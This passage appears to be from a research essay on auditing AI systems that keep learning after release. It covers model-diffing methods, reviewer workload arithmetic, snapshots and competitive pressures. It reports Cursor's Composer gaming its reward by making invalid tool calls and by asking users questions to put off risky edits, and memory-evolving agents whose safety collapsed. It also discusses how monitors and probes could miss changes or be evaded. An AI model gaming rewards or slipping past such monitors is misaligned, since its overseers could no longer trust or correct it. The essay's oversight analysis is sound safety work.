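A more general check might be to compare activations before and after an update and investigate further only if they differ. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tried this on a 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 already trained as an assistant. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools, then compared each copy with the original on at most 100 held-out examples.

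The activations hardly seemed to change. Their cosine similarity with the originals never fell below 0.96 at the three layers measured. But when Chopra passed them through a dictionary made for the original model, the features were much less similar. For the copy trained on logical inference, similarity at the deepest of the three layers was 0.740 after 400 training examples and 0.557 after 2,000. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the final figure.)

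A simple calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose that each activation consists of a part of length 5 that is the same for every input and a part of length 1 that carries the information about this input. If training turns the informative part by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity of the whole activation is

5² / (5² + 1²) = 25/26 ≈ 0.96

The overall similarity is then very high even though none of the old information remains, so an overseer who relied on the similarity of raw activations could miss a large change. The dictionary subtracts a fixed vector from each activation before breaking it into features, which can remove much of the constant part.

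Feature similarity can also exaggerate a change. These dictionaries set a feature to zero if it falls below a threshold, so a slight drop can make a feature disappear completely. A random disturbance of the same size might also have switched off many features, but Chopra doesn't report a comparison with one.

To find out which concepts had changed, Chopra looked up existing descriptions of the features that training switched on or off most often, and had a language model sort them into seven groups. After training on logical inference, which involved no programming, 40 per cent of these features at the deepest layer were about computer code, but that is only four features out of ten. Chopra also concludes that safety training mostly affects early layers, based on counts of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra took ten features from every direction of change that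 stood out, so the counts only show that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the paper's own similarity figures, safety training changed the features more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as did the other kinds of training.

Another limitation is that the feature descriptions were written for the original model, so they cover what each feature responded to before the update. If a feature for code becomes active on logic puzzles, this method can flag the change, but the feature's description will still be about code.

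### What a model was trained on

With other methods, researchers try to interpret the change itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues, examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

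The researchers took 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with these subjects and computed the average difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (activation after − activation before)

They then had the model translate δ into words. They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cat coffee".

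An automated agent built on GPT-5 received these results and could put five questions to both models. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the 33 models, and for 82 per cent when it could ask no questions. The best agent without the activation differences identified the subject for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The agent with the differences also got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the other agent.

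This is the clearest case of a method that detects something about what changed without anyone choosing a concept beforehand. But it depends on narrow training. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every text about a false fact, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the core topic. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. An AGI that learned from everything it encountered would be more like the chat models, though a long period of learning about one subject might still leave a detectable trace.

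The method also reveals what the training was about, but not how the system's concepts changed. The researchers think δ is a form of overfitting, in which the model keeps its new subject slightly active all the time because every training text was about it. A concept that changes only where it is relevant would barely affect the average, just as losing a rare feature barely raises a model's average prediction error. Few texts reveal their subject in the first five tokens anyway, so the concept would rarely be relevant there.

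### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two versions of a model at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues proposed it in 2024. It takes the activations x_A and x_B that the same text produces in the old and the new version, and computes a single set of features f from both:

f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

It then rebuilds each version's activations separately:

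x̂_A = D_A f + c_A

x̂_B = D_B f + c_B

The E and D matrices and the vectors b, c_A and c_B are all learned. Each feature therefore has two directions, d_A in the old version and d_B in the new one, and their lengths show where the feature is used. The ratio

‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

is near ½ for a feature that both versions share, near 0 for one that only the old version has, and near 1 for one that is new. If the code has merely turned, a feature keeps its ratio of about ½ while d_A and d_B point in different directions. So a crosscoder can, in principle, separate a change of encoding from the arrival of a new concept. As Galichin and colleagues describe, crosscoders trained on a base model and its fine-tuned version have found features specific to fine-tuning, such as ones for using tools and for apologising.

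Crosscoders are less suited to features that have taken on new uses. Because f is the same for both versions, a shared feature has to be active on the same texts in both. If an old feature also starts to respond to something else, the crosscoder has to represent this as one shared feature plus one new one. In the consent example, the new feature might be active on unread tick boxes, with a direction d_B close to that of the shared feature for consent. An interpreter who noticed the similar directions could work out that the concept had widened, but one who only read the list of new features might not.

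Some features may also seem new when they aren't. The training penalises large values of f and long directions, so it can shrink the old version's direction for a feature to zero if that version used the feature only weakly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* mentions another paper from the same year by Minder and colleagues that found methodological problems with crosscoders and proposed improvements.

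The same approach extends to more than two versions, with another pair of matrices for each. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses it to follow features across successive snapshots from a language model's original training. In stage-wise model diffing, an alternative, researchers train the old version's dictionary a little further on the new version and see which features move. Horn and Elliott (2025) adapted a one-layer model separately to children's stories and to the programming language Lua, then merged the two results. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, they used sparse autoencoders to study which features emerged, disappeared or persisted during this process.

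Of these methods, crosscoders come closest to showing what a system's concepts have changed to. In the harm example, a crosscoder trained on text that included pension schemes should find a new feature with the direction (0, 2). An interpreter would still have to name it, and if every text that activated it was about pensions, "pension funds" would seem as good a name as "indirect financial harm". The interpreter could test the second name with a text about a landlord who hides repair costs in the tenants' bills. If that text also activated the feature, the old monitor for harm would need new training examples.

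## What it would take to audit a system that does not stop learning

An interpreter might need an hour to work out what one new feature means, as in the pension example. Byrnes objects that a brain-like AGI would create such work faster than people could do it. His imaginary world model, with 10 million nodes and five edits a second, provides numbers for checking this with arithmetic. The other numbers in the calculation are guesses, so the results are only illustrative.

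### The workload

Examining each of the 10 million nodes once, at an hour per node, would take 10 million hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a team of 1,000 would need five years. If the system kept running, it would make about 790 million edits in that time and could change most of its billion connections. The team would have to work on a frozen copy or find a much quicker method.

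Keeping a finished map up to date is a smaller job. Five edits a second is 432,000 a day. Suppose that an automatic screen passes most of them and flags a share f for a person to examine, which takes c hours per edit. The number of people who have to work eight hours each day is

432,000 × f × c / 8

If the screen flags 0.1 per cent and each flagged edit takes an hour, 54 people can keep up. The system would also run at weekends, so the firm would need about 76 employees on five-day weeks. Other guesses give very different answers:

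| Share flagged | Time per edit | People needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1 hour | 54 |
| 1% | 1 hour | 540 |
| 0.1% | 40 hours | 2,160 |
| 100% | 1 hour | 54,000 |

Byrnes expects each re-analysis to be a huge research project, which would make c large. If 100,000 copies all learned separately, auditing them would take 5.4 million people instead of 54, but copies that shared one set of weights could share one audit.

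These figures don't account for dangerous edits that the screen passes. If one edit in a million is dangerous, there would be about 158 a year, and a screen that catches 95 per cent of them would miss about eight. Only one in roughly 1,050 flagged edits would be dangerous, so each reviewer would see one about every 130 working days and might well have stopped expecting it.

The screen can also become outdated. Across all the updates Duan tested, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught typically fell by 10 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the screen's catch rate fell from 95 to 85 per cent, it would miss about 24 dangerous edits a year instead of eight, and the reviewers could not tell from their workload.

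Some edits are dangerous only in combination. A system might learn on Monday that a certain account is never audited and on Thursday how to move money into it. A screen that checked each edit separately could pass both, so the firm would also need to test the whole system periodically.

### What developers can do that neuroscientists can't

Developers can return an AI system to an earlier state and record units they missed the first time, which a neuroscientist can't do after finding that a mouse's neural code has drifted.

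A company can log every change to a system that keeps learning. In Byrnes's world model, each entry would need two node numbers, the old and new strengths of the connection between them, and the time. At 30 bytes an entry, a day's edits would fill 13 megabytes. Logging every change is harder for neural networks, because one training step usually changes a great many weights slightly. A snapshot of a network with 27 billion weights takes 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving one every five hours would take about 95 terabytes a year. A company could easily afford that, but someone would still have to interpret the record.

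Developers can also give every version the same test inputs. They have to compare the results input by input, because a model that newly gets 50 questions right and 50 others wrong keeps the same average score. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Harmon and colleagues that exposes forgetting by separating such losses from gains. It also warns that a model can become harder to observe while its usual performance scores stay stable, which is a reason to use probes on the model's internals when rerunning the inputs, as well as checking the answers.

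Since software can be copied, researchers can analyse one copy while another works. They can also put a copy in a tempting or dangerous situation without affecting the system in use.

If an update turns out badly, developers can restore an earlier version. *Enmo Safety* (2026) does this for the safety software around a language model, though not for the model's weights. It permits only seven kinds of update, saves a snapshot for each, records them in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions, and can restore an earlier version exactly.

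With snapshots, developers can also find out when a fault appeared. They test the middle snapshot, discard the half of the record that cannot contain the change, and repeat. A snapshot every five hours gives about 1,750 a year, and since 2¹¹ is 2,048, eleven tests are enough to search a year's record. But this works only if the fault persists and the developers have a test for it. Rolling back to a snapshot from before the fault also discards anything useful the system has learned since, and it can't undo emails or payments the system has already sent.

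### Which AI systems learn while in use

The leading chat models do not change their weights while people use them. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes deployed language models as largely static. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, named continuous learning as an unsolved problem in an April interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

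Some narrower products come much closer. Cursor makes a code editor with its own model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, then tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor's website likewise describes several new versions a day. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the paper's account to March 2026. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and, according to the company, handles over 400 million requests a day.

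Each released version of Composer is frozen, so it is not quite an online learner. But at the fastest pace, an interpreter would have only five hours to study a version before the next one replaced it. The tests before release check for lost performance, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention inspecting the model's internal states.

Researchers have also built models that change some of their weights during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Google's Titans design, in which a small memory module updates itself whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. A later Google model, HOPE, has layers that learn at different speeds. It has at most 1.3 billion weights, and one roboticist doubted that it was ready for more than toy tasks.

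Google's sleep framework alternates between use and learning, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into previously unused weights, and then trains on examples it has generated. Google has tested the framework on tasks such as translation into unfamiliar languages, but the article describes its use in a product only as a possibility.

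People mean different things by "continual learning". Transformer reserves "learning" for changes to the weights and treats long prompts and stored notes as workarounds. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that, with enough scale, systems that use these workarounds will become indistinguishable from human learners. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, describes an ideal system that would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. An overseer told that a product learns continually therefore has to ask what changes and how often.

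An agent that keeps lasting notes already learns online, if learning includes storing knowledge. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes one such design, ReasoningBank. The agent stores experiences and later retrieves and acts on them, so its behaviour changes while the language model stays the same.

Continual learning can make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers let a coding agent accumulate memories and then gave it harmful instructions. Its refusal rate fell by 45 per cent, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In another scenario, an agent seemed stable until its safety collapsed in the sixtieth round. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often after researchers removed the memory.

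Notes of this kind are easier to audit than weights because they are usually text that people can read, and the probes still apply because the network has not changed. But probes can make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and an audit of the model alone would miss the notes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing the complete system, including its memory and tools, as people will use it.

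### When to repeat the audit

Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* points out that developers now do their safety evaluations before release because the weights won't change afterwards. Regulators also use the computing power spent on training, or the number of weights, as a rough guide to what a model can do. A small model that kept learning could become far more capable than regulators would expect from either figure. Mint's example is a law firm's model that learns from every opinion and every correction by a partner, and becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit. An evaluation on the day of release could not find this ability because the model would not have it yet.

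Freezing the system after one audit avoids this. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification, since benchmark reports, safety reviews and external approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file. But if the model behaves differently after learning, approval of the file gives little assurance about the new behaviour. Freezing the model entirely keeps the approval meaningful but stops the system from learning anything more. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but Byrnes thinks it would rule out the ambitious work that an AGI is meant to do.

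Learning in batches keeps much of the benefit of continual learning. The last audited version stays in service while the next one learns, and developers release the new version only once it has passed its audit. Google's sleep phase would give auditors a natural point to check the model before it goes back into use.

Composer shows what can go wrong between batches. Cursor used to discard training examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because it never got a negative reward for them. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its developers noticed the second problem because they were tracking how often it edited code, and they changed the reward.

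A decline like this can be too small to see from one version to the next. If each version edited 1 per cent less often than the one before, editing would fall by about 29 per cent over a week of five-hour cycles. Auditors should therefore compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor. They also need tests that were not used to train or select the new version, because it may have learned to pass the ones that were.

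Auditing every batch wastes effort if most batches change little, so developers might re-audit only when some measured change crosses a threshold. Choosing the measure is difficult, and size alone is a poor one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra altered 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. That edit would probably have fallen below a threshold based on the number of changed weights.

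Duan recommends using the kind of update to decide when to recheck the probes, with a new check after any fine-tuning. For a system that never stops learning, every update is a kind of fine-tuning, so every update would require a check. Shire and Kim's check on stored harmless prompts is more promising here because it separated most of the damaging changes from the rest. But it protects only the probes that developers already have, and an attacker could evade it. Even a good measure of gradual change might give no warning of a collapse like the one in the sixtieth round.

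Developers could instead let only part of the system learn. In a network whose layers run in order, the layers before the learning part still respond to an input the same way, so their labels stay valid. But the later layers receive altered signals, and even a small learning part can alter them a lot. The LoRA corrections in Duan's tests had far fewer weights than the matrices they corrected, yet they made many probes stale. Liu adds that systems with several parts learning in parallel become hard to control, because people can't tell which part is making the mistakes.

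### Handing the re-analysis to machines

Byrnes asked Forch how an automatic check of an AGI's plans and edits would work. For one narrow kind of change to a language model, there is now an answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, present an audit called TRACE that needs only the weights. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on examples of the responses it should give.)

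They start with a trusted model and fine-tune separate copies to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary work such as mathematics. The average change in weights among the copies trained to comply is μ_C. Averaging the other two groups, with equal importance for each, gives a harmless reference μ_N. TRACE then looks for the mixture of the two that comes closest to an unknown update ΔW:

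ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Neither coefficient may be negative. The score is the harmful part of the mixture:

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

Coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, give a score of 0.25. The score correctly ranks updates by their share of harmful training examples, but it does not estimate that share. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned 760 models on data with between 0 and 100 per cent harmful examples. Within each of four model families, the rank correlation between the score and that percentage was at least 0.986.

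The score also reflects what the model learned to do, not just what it read. In one test, both models in each pair saw the same harmful prompts, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished them with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the overall size of the weight change. Four to eight reference copies of each kind gave nearly the same results as sixteen, so the audit needs some computing in advance but no human reading of individual updates.

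For an AGI, the main limitation is that someone has to choose which harm to look for and train copies of the model that show it beforehand. Bao and colleagues looked for compliance with harmful requests, in models with at most 32 billion weights. An overseer looking for an intention to deceive would need different copies, and might not know how to train one with that intention.

Harmful training could also become harder to detect as the system keeps learning, because the score depends more on the proportion of harmful examples than on their number. Suppose 10 per cent of one week's training is harmful, and the next nine weeks each add the same amount of harmless training. A score for the whole change from the original model would then cover training that was only 1 per cent harmful, and the scores were least consistent at such low proportions. Auditors could score each week's change separately,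 but the references describe changes to the original model and may fit less well as the system moves away from it.

A more general auditor might be another AI. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports on the same work with GPT-6 Astra, by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collaborators. Astra worked out from a network's weights alone that it had been trained to play the video game Pong. This is encouraging for efforts to automate the work measured by c, the hours per item. But the models Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than itself, and Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra probably succeeded because it had learned from earlier experiments by people. An AGI's auditor would have to understand a system about as complex as itself, and the AGI's overseers would need some reason to trust the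 auditor.

### Whether a careful firm can keep up

Byrnes argues that a firm that keeps pausing its AGI for analysis will lose to a careless one that doesn't. This assumes that pausing sets a firm back and that rivals won't pause. He reasons similarly in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, where he argues that a firm whose AGI had no preferences about the distant future would lose to a less cautious company whose AGI did.

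If a system stops for P hours after every R hours of work, it works for a share

R / (R + P)

of the time. An hour's audit after every 23 hours of work leaves it running for 96 per cent of the time, while a five-day audit after every day of work leaves 17 per cent. The second firm would be in serious trouble.

This premise is weaker for software, because the last audited version can keep working while people examine a copy of the next. The audit then delays the new version without interrupting the firm's work. How much the delay matters depends on how much better each new version is. When Cursor tested an improved Composer against the old one, users kept 2.28 per cent more of its edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. A competitor could survive being that far behind. An AGI inventing a new science might gain much more from each round of learning, and its lead could grow.

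Delay also interferes with training. Jackson and colleagues want each version to learn from feedback on its own behaviour, because feedback on an older version makes training harder and more likely to push a change too far. A five-hour cycle makes this possible, but a month-long audit of every version would prevent it.

If continually learning AIs earned as much as Byrnes thinks they could, pausing them for an audit would cost far more than hiring auditors. In his exchange with Forch, he imagined a hundred AIs as good at business as Jeff Bezos, which could in principle earn 25 trillion dollars over twenty years. That is 3.4 billion dollars a day, so stopping them all for a week would cost about 24 billion. If each AI needed the 76 reviewers from the earlier calculation, at 200,000 dollars a year each, the reviewers would cost about 1.5 billion dollars a year, or 0.12 per cent of the income.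 A firm with such a system could afford thousands of auditors, as long as they could work without stopping it. The main obstacle would be building a screen good enough to leave them only 0.1 per cent of the edits to review.

Whether rivals would skip the audit depends partly on rules. If every firm had to audit each version, none would gain by being careless, and even a slow audit would delay them all about equally. Some leading companies favour coordination. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has set out what AI legislation should contain in a second essay on pacing the frontier. OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by how well its base models predict text, and has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. These steps are evidence that not every firm will simply race, but they concern the development of new models and might not extend to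 changes that a deployed system makes as it learns.

Such rules would also need a way to catch a firm that cheated. Search Engine Journal notes that if Google put its sleep framework into use, its models' knowledge would change on a schedule that nobody outside the company could see. Inspectors would need access to the update logs and some assurance that the logs were complete.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to audit. In the preprint that The Rio Times describes, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and some graded maths problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, and the process took a few hours on one graphics chip. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want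 a person to approve every model made this way. A regulator could require that of a company with a data centre, but would find it much harder to enforce on someone with a single chip.
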